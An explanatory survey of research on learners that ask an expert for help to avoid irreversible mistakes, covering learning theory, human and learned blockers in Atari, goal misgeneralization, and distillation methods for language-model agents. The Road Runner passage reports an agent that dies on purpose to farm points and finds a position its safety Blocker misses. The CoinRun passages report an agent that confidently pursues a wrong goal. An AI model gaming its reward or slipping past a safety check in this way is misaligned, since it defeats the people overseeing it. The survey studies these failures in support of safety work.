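Many guarantees in learning theory ensure only that the average loss per step approaches zero, which is too weak when a mistake can be irreparable. Suppose a learner makes about √T errors in T steps, and each error has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. In 10,000 steps it makes 100 errors and has a 0.6% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In a million steps its error rate is ten times lower, but it makes 1,000 errors and has practically no chance of avoiding catastrophe. For the total risk to approach zero, each error has to become less dangerous as the number of errors grows.

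### Asking an expert who already knows what is safe

In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the agent at each step either acts alone or queries an expert and takes the action the expert gives. The expert follows a fixed policy, which need not be optimal. The agent never observes the survival probabilities, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe has happened, so it can learn about danger only from the expert's answers.

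Regret is the expert's probability of surviving the sequence of states minus the agent's. The version that Plaut and colleagues presented in 2025 instead compares the logarithms of the two probabilities, which is stricter when the expert is poor. If the expert has a 1% chance of surviving and the agent 0.01%, the plain difference is less than one percentage point, although the expert is 100 times as likely to survive. In both versions, the agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks should approach zero as T grows.

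An agent in a complex world rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so an answer has to be useful in other states too. The model therefore assumes *local generalization*. Let p(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s. For any two states s and s′,

|p(s, π\*(s)) − p(s, π\*(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

Reusing the expert's action from a nearby state is almost as safe as asking again, and L limits how fast the safety can change with distance. For example, suppose the state is the width of a cup in centimetres and L is 0.02. If the technician chose a firm grip for a cup 8.0 cm wide, using the same grip on a cup 8.1 cm wide adds at most 0.02 · 0.1 = 0.002 to the risk.

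### Why rare questions fail in general

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even under these assumptions, if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. This means that the agent almost certainly doesn't survive in a situation where the expert certainly would.

In a small version of the construction, the state is a number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and L is 1. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other has a risk that peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Which action is safe varies between sections without a pattern, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

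Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps with random states. These cover at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in the other 9,000 or more. It picks the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each error carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 0.001%.

In this task, 10,000 well-placed questions, only 1% of the steps, would be enough. The general result is much harsher because the sections can become narrower as the task gets longer, so any algorithm whose share of questions shrinks, however slowly, will fail on some pattern with narrow enough sections.

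### An algorithm that asks in unfamiliar states

The agent can do much better if the expert's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* combines a standard learning method, called Hedge, with a check for unfamiliar states:

1. The learner gives equal weight to each candidate policy. If there are infinitely many, it uses a finite set that approximates them.
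2. At each step it asks the expert with a small fixed probability. It then lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
3. On the other steps it draws a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks at the action that candidate proposes.
4. It finds the nearest stored state in which the expert chose *that same action*. If this state is further away than a threshold, the learner asks, takes the expert's action and stores the answer.
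5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Step 4 resembles CRSAIL's distance rule, except that it compares the current state only with states where the expert chose the proposed action. Suppose the learner proposes a firm grip, and the technician chose a gentle grip for an almost identical cup. That answer doesn't support the firm grip, so the learner asks unless the technician also chose a firm grip in a similar state.

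The weights keep the number of errors low, and the check limits the risk each error adds. If the threshold is δ, a wrong action that passes the check adds at most L · δ to the risk. With 1,000 errors and L · δ = 1/100,000, the total added risk is at most about 1%. The learner uses a stricter threshold from the start for a longer task, so its total risk can shrink as T grows, even though risk can only accumulate during any one run.

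The proof needs a measure of how simple the policy class is. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of states on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. Take the rule "grip firmly if the cup is wider than c", with one policy for each value of c. Either grip is possible for a single cup, but no value of c gives a firm grip on the narrower of two cups and a gentle grip on the wider one, so the VC dimension is 1. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of errors that an adversary can force on even the best learner by choosing the states one at a time. It is infinite for the same rule, because the adversary can keep presenting widths ever closer to c.

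Regret and the rate of questions both approach zero if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the states are not too concentrated, meaning that no small region is vastly more likely than it would be under a uniform draw. These are the usual conditions for learning when no mistake is irreparable, so catastrophes do not make a class of policies unlearnable if the agent has an expert to ask and local generalization holds. Without local generalization, a single departure from the expert's choice could be irreparable, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the problem is then impossible even when the VC dimension is finite and the states are not too concentrated.

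### Actions with lasting effects

This first model scores the agent and the expert on the same states. It leaves out much of what makes a mistake irreparable, since a bad action may lead to a state the expert would never have entered.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the gap with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward for ever, the other to low reward for ever. Once the agent is in Hell, all its actions are equally good, so comparing it with the expert on the agent's own states reveals almost nothing wrong. Plaut et al. instead compare the total rewards of the agent and the expert when each runs separately from the same start. If the expert goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is T − 1. The agent is never reset and has no prior knowledge of the environment.

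Their proof converts one learning algorithm into another in three reductions:

| Reduction | What changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An algorithm that sees the right action after every step now sees it only on a random share of steps | The expert's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the sense above |
| 2 | The algorithm also asks in unfamiliar states | The learner can measure distances between states exactly, and local generalization holds for safety |
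| 3 | Nothing changes in the algorithm, but the score is now total reward | Borrowing the expert's action from a nearby state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state |

The third reduction works because only the agent's errors can make its route diverge from the expert's. Suppose the agent makes 20 errors, and each changes the probabilities for the next state by at most 0.0001. The chance that the routes ever diverge is then at most 0.002. In a task of 1,000 steps worth up to one point each, the agent therefore loses at most 2 points on average from diverging, plus whatever it loses directly from the 20 wrong actions.

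The result is the first guarantee of its kind for environments with infinitely many states. In their earlier guarantees, both from 2019, Maillard and colleagues and Kosoy assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. However, Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than its expert if the expert acts safely and sometimes takes the best action, while the newer result guarantees only that the agent will match the expert.

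If n numbers describe a state, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls slowly, roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), and so does the agent's average regret per step. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the share depends on n.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of questions over a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
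| 3 | 18% | 10⁸ |
| 6 | 37% | 10¹⁴ |

At five steps a second, 10¹⁴ steps would take more than 600,000 years. The number is so large because covering the space of states takes many answers. With points 0.1 apart, covering a range from 0 to 1 takes about ten answers, but covering every combination of values from six such ranges takes about a million. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that starting from recorded data could improve them considerably. Their algorithm also takes too much computation for practical use.

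### Pessimism in place of distance

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the same problem with an agent that keeps a set of *world-models*, which are complete hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each world-model and has no measure of distance.

To choose an action, the agent collects its most probable world-models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. To decide whether to ask the expert, it draws one world-model and one model of the expert at random from its beliefs and computes the reward the expert would get. It asks if the expert's reward exceeds its own worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case expected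 reward is zero.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose the arm has never spilled water into its motor. One of its world-models matches the real world exactly until such a spill, after which every reward is zero forever. Nothing the arm has seen can count against this model, so if β is high enough, the model stays in the set, and any plan that includes a spill has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks for help.

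If the agent initially gives the zero-reward model probability w, the chance that it ever causes the event without the expert's involvement is at most (1 − β)/w. With w = 1%, a β of 0.9999 limits this chance to at most 1%. The designer does not have to describe the event or even think of it. But w may be tiny for a complicated event, which requires a β extremely close to 1. The agent also avoids useful novelties unless the expert introduces them.

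In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its expert, and its probability of asking approaches zero. It can still outperform the expert by choosing better among familiar actions. If the expert tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one yields more reward, the agent learns to prefer that one.

Cohen and Hutter avoid the assumption that similar states call for similar actions, but their approach has major drawbacks. The true world has to be among the agent's models, the computation is feasible only for very simple sets of models, and the proofs give no rate at which the agent reaches the expert's level. They also compare the agent with an expert who starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already fallen into a trap only has to do as well as the expert could from inside it. Later work by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues fixes this problem and gives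 rates, but it needs a reliable measure of distance between states.

### A human who blocks dangerous actions

Both lines of theory rely on the expert to show a safe action when the agent asks. An expert can also watch the agent and veto its actions. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used this method to try to train agents on Atari games without a single catastrophe. The method is now mainly of historical interest, but the paper's estimate of the labour involved still matters.

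A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A small image-recognition network, the *Blocker*, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training, which ran at full speed.

The researchers chose the catastrophes themselves: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. In all three games, a person can prevent the catastrophe at the last moment without any skill at the game. Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

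Agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes but were free to act never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3, so it occasionally had to repeat the mistake to relearn to avoid it. A safeguard therefore has to stay in place after the agent seems to have learned.

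Road Runner was harder because the agent gained from dying. It could lose a life at the right moment to repeat the first level, where it could collect more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for the Coyote in the top right corner, a position the Blocker did not classify as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. If deaths are independent, the agent still has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 frames.

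Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time a person needs for one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which comes to about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. If they had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it can fall from, they estimated at least a year.

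The formula implies that the safer an agent already is, the longer a person has to watch it before seeing enough dangerous actions to train a Blocker. The person would spend less time watching if the agent looked for dangers early, or if the person were called only near dangerous or unfamiliar states. The second approach works only if the rule for calling the person never misses a new kind of catastrophe.

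Later researchers developed methods for both blocking dangerous actions and calling for help. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) added demonstrations to human takeovers. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues trained agents to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as an object knocked off a table, and to call a person only when needed. UniIntervene++, an October 2026 successor to *UniIntervene*, trains a second agent alongside the learner to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

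As Cohen and Hutter point out, a person with a veto may also fail to recognise that a strange sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have acted that way themselves. Asking the person for an action instead avoids this problem. The same problem arose at the corner in Road Runner, where a program held the veto.

### Asking when the learned goal is wrong

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal skilfully and confidently. In *goal misgeneralization*, it learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether asking for help prevents the resulting damage.

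One study used CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in the test, where an agent that had learned to run to the right often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, served as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, it took the expert's action for one step. It asked only after training and did not learn from the answers.

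Five rules triggered a question when the agent seemed unsure of its next action, for instance when its entropy was high. Across 1,000 levels, all five beat never asking, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when the coin appeared in the wrong place, which was when it needed help, because it knew how to run to the right and was confident in doing so.

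Two more rules used a detector of unusual inputs, one applied to the screen image and the other to the agent's internal representation of it. Both did better than the first five. But asking at random on the same share of steps beat the rules based on action probabilities and roughly matched the detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because some came early in the level, before the agent had gone wrong.

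Two rules trained on the test levels themselves, with full access to the expert, show how much better a rule could be. Both did far better than every other rule. The one that saw the screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible, on 6.1% of steps compared with 13.4%. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent's network had apparently never represented the coin, because running to the right had always been enough to earn the reward. A rule that relies on such a network cannot detect that the coin has moved.

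Trinh and colleagues name the late questions and the poor internal representation as the main weaknesses. They also note that one-step help does not account for the effort of switching control, and that an agent might need less help if it learned from the answers.

The rules that work best in one game may not work best elsewhere. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a tuned probability beat more elaborate rules in several. Rules based on action probabilities clearly beat the detector of unusual inputs in 10 environments, whereas the detector did better in CoinRun. Choosing a better threshold helped little in most environments, but a rule trained with access to the expert and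 the test environment did much better in 10. The experts were programs and every question carried the same penalty, so these comparisons don't show how the methods would work with a tired or busy person.

Danesh and colleagues also offer a way to choose a rule for when the agent should ask for help, before the expert is available. The builder trains a weaker copy of the agent on only a few of the training tasks, then lets it ask the fully trained agent for help on the rest. The rule that works best in this rehearsal is then used with the real agent. The builder needs a rough idea of how badly the real agent will do in its new environment, and the method worked poorly where the rehearsal differed much from the real test.

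### Where the guarantees stop

CoinRun also exposes the theory's weakest assumption, that the distance between states reflects what matters for safety. The algorithms of Plaut and his co-authors depend only on the distance to states the expert has labelled, not on the learner's confidence. But the coin fills only a few pixels of the screen, so moving it changes the image less than changing the background does. If two nearly identical images call for different actions, and the wrong one is dangerous, L has to be enormous. The regret bound grows in proportion to L, so it soon becomes too loose to guarantee anything. The agent's internal representation may even map both images to the same point, in which case no value of L is large enough.

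Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give a medical example. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description that treats size as a plain number breaks the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to have this better description, but it needs a detector of unfamiliar states that behaves as if it used one. They compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unusual inputs, which nobody has.

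The guarantees also depend on how safe the expert is, because regret measures how far the agent falls short of the expert. If the technician is 99.9% safe on each step, an agent with zero regret still has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that it may be better not to pursue an application if no expert is almost always safe in it. The expert must also be safe in the unfamiliar states where the agent asks for help, which are also the states where a person has the least experience.

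The expert must answer before the agent acts, which at the rates in the table above may mean standing by for a large share of a very long run. Saunders and colleagues mention a less demanding arrangement, in which the system blocks any action that might lead somewhere new and sends it to a person to judge later. Waiting for the answer is safe for a robot arm holding an empty cup, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. The car's builder needs to give it a safe way to stop before requests for help can protect anyone.

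## Language-model agents that learn from a stronger model

A language-model agent that is repairing a program can pause until an expert answers, whereas an agent driving a car in fast traffic can't. The expert is usually a larger or more specialised model, so human fatigue doesn't limit how many near-identical questions the agent can ask. The answers still require money or computing time, and the builder has to decide what to ask for, when to ask, and how to train on the result.

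### States, actions and the bill

A language model writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), each token is an action, and the state is the task plus all the text so far. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* uses larger steps. There, an action is a whole turn, in which the agent reasons and then issues a command, such as one that opens a file or runs a test. The state before turn t is

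sₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where x is the task, each a is an earlier action and each o is what the environment returned.

A language-model agent's state includes its own earlier reasoning. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, point out that distribution shift can come from this text as well as from the files the agent has changed. Their coding tasks take up to 80 turns. If the agent blames the wrong file for a bug early on, that conclusion stays in the history and influences every later turn.

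A query can ask the teacher to score text the learner has written, write the next turn, or continue until the task is finished. Scoring is more efficient than writing because the large model processes the whole text in one pass, rather than running a pass for every token. Commercial providers usually charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and the number it reads grows quickly in long tasks. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a teacher that rereads the full history at each of 40 turns reads 820,000 tokens in total, unless the system can reuse its earlier processing.

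Some teachers can answer only certain kinds of query. Scoring requires the teacher's probabilities for text it did not write, so *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* rules out scoring with closed models such as GPT and Gemini. A provider's terms of service can also restrict using its model's answers to train other models, especially competing ones, so builders should read the terms before collecting data.

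### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, a small model (the *student*) trains on text that a large model has written. This is behaviour cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student does the writing:

1. The student writes an answer to a task.
2. The teacher reads the answer and returns the probability it would have given to each token, given the text before it.
3. The system computes a score for each token, Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_S(yₜ | sₜ), where yₜ is the token, π_T is the teacher and π_S is the student.
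4. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the loop repeats.

If the student wrote "multiply" with probability 0.5 and the teacher would have written it with probability 0.05, the score is log(0.05/0.5) = −2.3. If the teacher's probability is 0.9, the score is +0.6. The loss is the average over the student's own answers of

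L = Σₜ [log π_S(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_T(yₜ | sₜ)].

This quantity is the *reverse KL divergence* from student to teacher. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that it penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, but not for leaving out some of what the teacher might write. When there are two good solutions, a student trained this way tends to settle on one of them, whereas a robot trained on squared error would average a firm grip and a gentle one.

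Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model's scores were lowest for the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it followed predictably from the preceding text. A reward for correct answers would have marked the whole attempt as wrong without showing where it went wrong.

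The system can also compare the two models' probabilities for every possible token, which gives a less noisy signal. But *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that transferring and storing them takes a lot of bandwidth and storage. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* compares only the student's 16 most probable tokens. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common choice is to score only the token the student wrote.

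Thinking Machines cite DAgger as an inspiration. In both methods, the learner's behaviour determines which states the expert judges, as *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) states explicitly, and the expert is queried at every state the learner visits. DAgger's expert supplies the right action, while Thinking Machines' teacher scores the action the student took. DAgger also keeps the labels from every round, while Thinking Machines use fresh text each round. If the student never writes the right token, scores for its other tokens can't reveal what the right one is. Thinking Machines therefore train the student on recorded examples first, much as WARM-STAGGER starts with cloning.

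### What distillation saves

Thinking Machines first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 worked examples. The trained model solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They then compared two ways of raising this to 70%. Compute is in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.

| Training | Score | Teacher's compute | Student's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start: 400,000 examples | 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
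| Then cloning, up to 2 million examples | About 70% (extrapolated) | 34 | 15 |
| Or on-policy distillation, 77,000 problems | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Distillation used about a ninth of the compute estimated for training on 2 million examples if the extra examples already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher had to write them. These ratios seem to leave out the initial training that both methods share. With that included, and with the teacher writing all the examples, distillation used a little under a quarter of the compute. Nobody trained the model on 2 million examples, so the comparison assumes that the trend continues to that size.

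The Qwen3 team reported that reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of processor time to reach 67.6% on the same competition, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In another test, Thinking Machines improved a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for the teacher, and used 50 to 100 times less compute. Distillation scores every token, so an answer of a thousand tokens gives a thousand scores, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole answer. However, distillation requires a teacher that has already been trained.

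The expert can be an earlier version of the same model rather than a stronger model. When Thinking Machines trained a model on company documents, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Further training with the earlier version as the teacher raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

### Letting the teacher finish the job

In a task with many turns, a weak student may go wrong in the first few and never recover. The teacher then scores a hopeless attempt, much like an expert answering questions about a bicycle that is already falling. Lauffer and colleagues avoid this with *on-policy expert corrections*:

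1. The learner works on a coding task alone for a random number of turns, up to 30.
2. The expert takes over and continues to the end. It sees the full history, but nothing tells it that another model wrote the earlier turns.
3. The system runs the program's tests and discards the attempt if any test fails.
4. The learner trains on the expert's turns only.

In one attempt, the learner spent 29 turns looking for a bug without success. The expert then found the bug, fixed it and tested the repair. Recordings in which the expert works from the start would rarely contain such a recovery.

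The main test was SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 real software problems. The learner had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 expert attempts.

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert attempts | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 complete attempts | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 complete attempts | 40.0% |
| Corrections, without removing repetitive attempts | 36.4% |
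| Corrections, training on the learner's turns too | 31.8% |

A mixture with fewer than 2,000 attempts beat 3,000 complete expert attempts. But training on the learner's own turns erased almost all of the gain (last row), even though every attempt had ended in success. Successful attempts can still include bad steps, and in some the learner had read the same files over and over. Lauffer and colleagues removed attempts in which the learner repeated an identical command three times or read files 20 times in a row. These made up under 4% of the data, but leaving them in lowered the result by 3.6 points.

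Late takeovers seemed slightly more useful. Training on equal amounts of data from takeovers in turns 0 to 6, 7 to 15 and 16 to 30 led to scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The highest and lowest scores differ by only eight problems, so the evidence is weak, but it fits a separate finding that the learner's histories moved away from the expert's most sharply between turns 10 and 30. Lauffer and colleagues did not compare random takeovers with ones triggered by uncertainty or lack of progress.

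*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* stays closer to the original algorithm. At every turn, the teacher writes the action it would take, but the share of turns it controls falls towards zero during training. Its early turns help the student reach productive states. The teacher can be a closed model because the method needs only its text output.

With students of 4 and 8 billion parameters, this method solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the 466 SWE-bench problems that the researchers could run. On-policy distillation solved 23.4% and 26.2%, and cloning solved 22.9% and 23.4%. The lead over distillation is about 18 problems in each case and could be partly luck, although the three methods ranked in the same order for both students. The comparison matched the amount of training but not the teacher's computation. Writing an answer at every turn takes much more computation than scoring one, so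 distillation might do better if the teacher's computation were also matched.

### Asking only when the teacher could succeed

A query is wasted if the teacher can't solve the task either. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid such queries when training a small web agent that is already in use. Tasks arrive one at a time, and only the first attempt at each counts. The aim is to succeed as often as possible within separate limits on teacher calls and on tokens used for training.

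After a failure, the system can pay GPT-4o to try the same task. If GPT-4o succeeds, the agent trains on the pair of attempts, with the teacher's as the better one. To decide whether to pay, the system looks up the ten most similar tasks on which it has already called the teacher and computes

p = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/0.16).

Here yᵢ is 1 if the teacher succeeded on task i and 0 if it failed, and dᵢ measures how much that task's name and goal differ from the current task's. The system calls the teacher if p is at least a set threshold, which is 0.35 on one benchmark and 0.30 on the other. It also calls the teacher if the weights add up to less than 0.5, because it then has too little evidence to decide against calling.

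Suppose the memory holds three tasks at distances 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, with weights 0.73, 0.54 and 0.15. If the teacher solved only the nearest task, p = 0.73/1.42 = 0.51 and the system asks the teacher. If the teacher solved only the furthest, p = 0.15/1.42 = 0.11 and the system does not ask.

This gate estimates whether the expert can help, which the confidence rules in Avraham and Mirsky's experiments could not do. But skipped tasks add nothing to the memory, so a few unlucky failures by the teacher can stop the system from asking about a kind of task the teacher could often solve.

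The system also selects which turns to train on. It keeps the three or four actions from the teacher's attempt that the student was least likely to take. It keeps the same number from the student's failed attempt, choosing the actions to which the student gave the highest probability, since the student is most likely to repeat those. In one task, the agent had to enter a word beginning with "Gua" and ending with "uam". The system kept the teacher's steps for producing "Guaguam" and dropped its final click on the submit button, which the student could already manage. It also kept two premature submissions and the misspelling "Guamau" from the student's attempt. Because a probable action in a failed attempt may be correct, this rule can also penalise good habits.

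One way to train on the pair is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), with the loss

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(τ_T)/π_ref(τ_T)) − log(π(τ_S)/π_ref(τ_S))]).

τ_T and τ_S are the selected parts of the teacher's and student's attempts, log π(τ) is the average log-probability of their actions, π_ref is the student before the update, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss is the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model. A variant called SimPO drops π_ref and requires the better attempt to lead by a margin.

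The student had 3 billion parameters. The benchmarks were MiniWoB, with 125 short tasks such as filling in forms, and TimeWarp, with 150 longer ones. The student without teaching solved 30 tasks on MiniWoB and 14 on TimeWarp, while GPT-4o solved 84 and 73. Compute is the number of operations used to train the student, in units of 10¹⁵.

| Method | MiniWoB: solved | Teacher calls | Compute | TimeWarp: solved | Teacher calls | Compute |
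|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the teacher's successes | 29 | 95 | 6.2 | 17 | 128 | 22.8 |
| DPO, ask after every failure | 37.5 | 87 | 16.7 | 41 | 105 | 60.3 |
| DPO with gate | 38 | 70.5 | 14.4 | 39.5 | 82 | 59.0 |
| DPO with gate and turn selection | 40.5 | 65 | 8.5 | 39 | 76.5 | 20.4 |
| SimPO, ask after every failure | 44.5 | 76.5 | 10.9 | 50 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| SimPO with gate | 42 | 55.5 | 8.9 | 46 | 73 | 38.2 |
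| SimPO with gate and turn selection | 40.5 | 63.5 | 5.9 | 46 | 77 | 19.9 |

The full method reduced teacher calls by 22.6% and the student's compute by 52.1% on average. Zhang and colleagues describe its success as comparable, which is fair for DPO but generous for SimPO, where it solved four fewer tasks on each benchmark. Switching from DPO to SimPO raised success more than the gate or turn selection did, and also reduced the number of calls.

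Zhang and colleagues tested the gate separately by replaying 111 failures on TimeWarp, of which the teacher could solve 40. The gate made 85 calls and obtained 35 useful demonstrations, a modest gain over the roughly 31 expected from the same number of random calls. They did not test turn selection against randomly chosen turns. Turn selection saves compute, but the saving may come from using fewer turns rather than from choosing the right ones.

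### Choosing which answers people compare

DPO can also train on people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. These comparisons are expensive to collect, so active learning seems a natural way to choose which pairs people compare.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-stage rule that selects prompts by entropy and then filters pairs of answers by the gap between their estimated rewards. With β = 1 and a gap of four points, for example, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% probability that the person will choose the answer with the higher estimated reward, so there is little reason to request that label.

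In these tests, active selection brought little or no benefit over random pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests that the model's fresh answers already provide plenty of useful comparisons, and that modern models have learned so much in earlier training that careful selection adds little. The result held with several automatic judges, including GPT-5, but it covers only one selection rule and models of up to 7 billion parameters. It also doesn't show how selection would work with human judges, who find some pairs harder to compare than others. Random pairs are still the sensible starting point, and builders should test any cleverer rule against them.

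### Training a model to call the expert

An agent can also use reinforcement learning to learn when to ask for help. Singi and colleagues' agent needed about 70,000 calls to the expert, which is feasible when the expert is a program.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RelayLLM*, train a small model to write a command that hands the next n tokens to a larger one. The small model chooses n and resumes when the larger model has finished. It first learns the form of the command from examples with calls at random places. Reinforcement learning then teaches it when to call, in the simplest version with the reward

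r = 1(correct) − ρ,

where ρ is the larger model's share of the answer. A correct answer with 1% expert text earns 0.99.

A second version accounts for difficulty by comparing several attempts at each question. Attempts that succeed without help earn 1.5. If only attempts with help succeed, those without it lose 1 point. If every attempt fails, those that called the expert still earn ρ, which encourages the model to keep asking the expert on hard questions.

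The student had 1.7 billion parameters and the expert 8 billion. Huang and colleagues tested the student on six sets of mathematics problems, then blocked the call command to see what it could do alone. The table shows the percentage of problems the student solved.

| Training | Expert's share of text | Four easier sets: with calls | Alone | Two hardest sets: with calls | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
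| Reinforcement learning, no expert | – | – | 59.5 | – | 13.2 |
| Simple reward | 0.43% | 66.0 | 61.1 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| Difficulty reward | 1.07% | 66.8 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 11.9 |

The student learned a little from the expert on easier problems, but on the hardest ones it mostly learned to rely on the expert. The reward that encouraged more calls also left the student weaker when working alone. Dependence was sensitive to small changes in this reward. Reducing the bonus for independent success from 1.5 to 1 raised the expert's share of the written text from 1.07% to 4.10% but hardly changed accuracy. Removing the reward for calling the expert on unsolved questions lowered the share to 0.65% and average accuracy by two points. These shares exclude the problem and the student's work, which the expert must read at each call.

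*xRouter* (2025) trains a model to choose among other models at different prices, with the reward

R = success · (K − λC).

Success is 1 or 0, K is a fixed bonus, C is the total price of the calls and λ sets how much the price matters. The price is deducted from the reward only when the agent succeeds. Suppose K = λ = 1 and a call raises the chance of success from 5% to 15%. The call is then worthwhile at any price below about 0.67, because 0.15 · (1 − 0.67) is about 0.05, the expected reward without the call. If the price were deducted whether or not the agent succeeded, as in RelayLLM's simple reward, the limit would be 0.10. For a builder who pays for every call, *xRouter*'s formula is therefore likely to encourage overspending on questions that the agent will probably get wrong anyway.

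A builder can train a learner to work without an expert by withdrawing the expert's help during training. In *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a model with 7 billion parameters can consult up to three copies of a 32-billion-parameter expert at once. At training step s, each expert answer reaches the learner with probability 1/s, so the learner gets every answer at step 1 and about one in a hundred at step 100. The reward depends on the learner's final answer and does not penalize calls to the expert.

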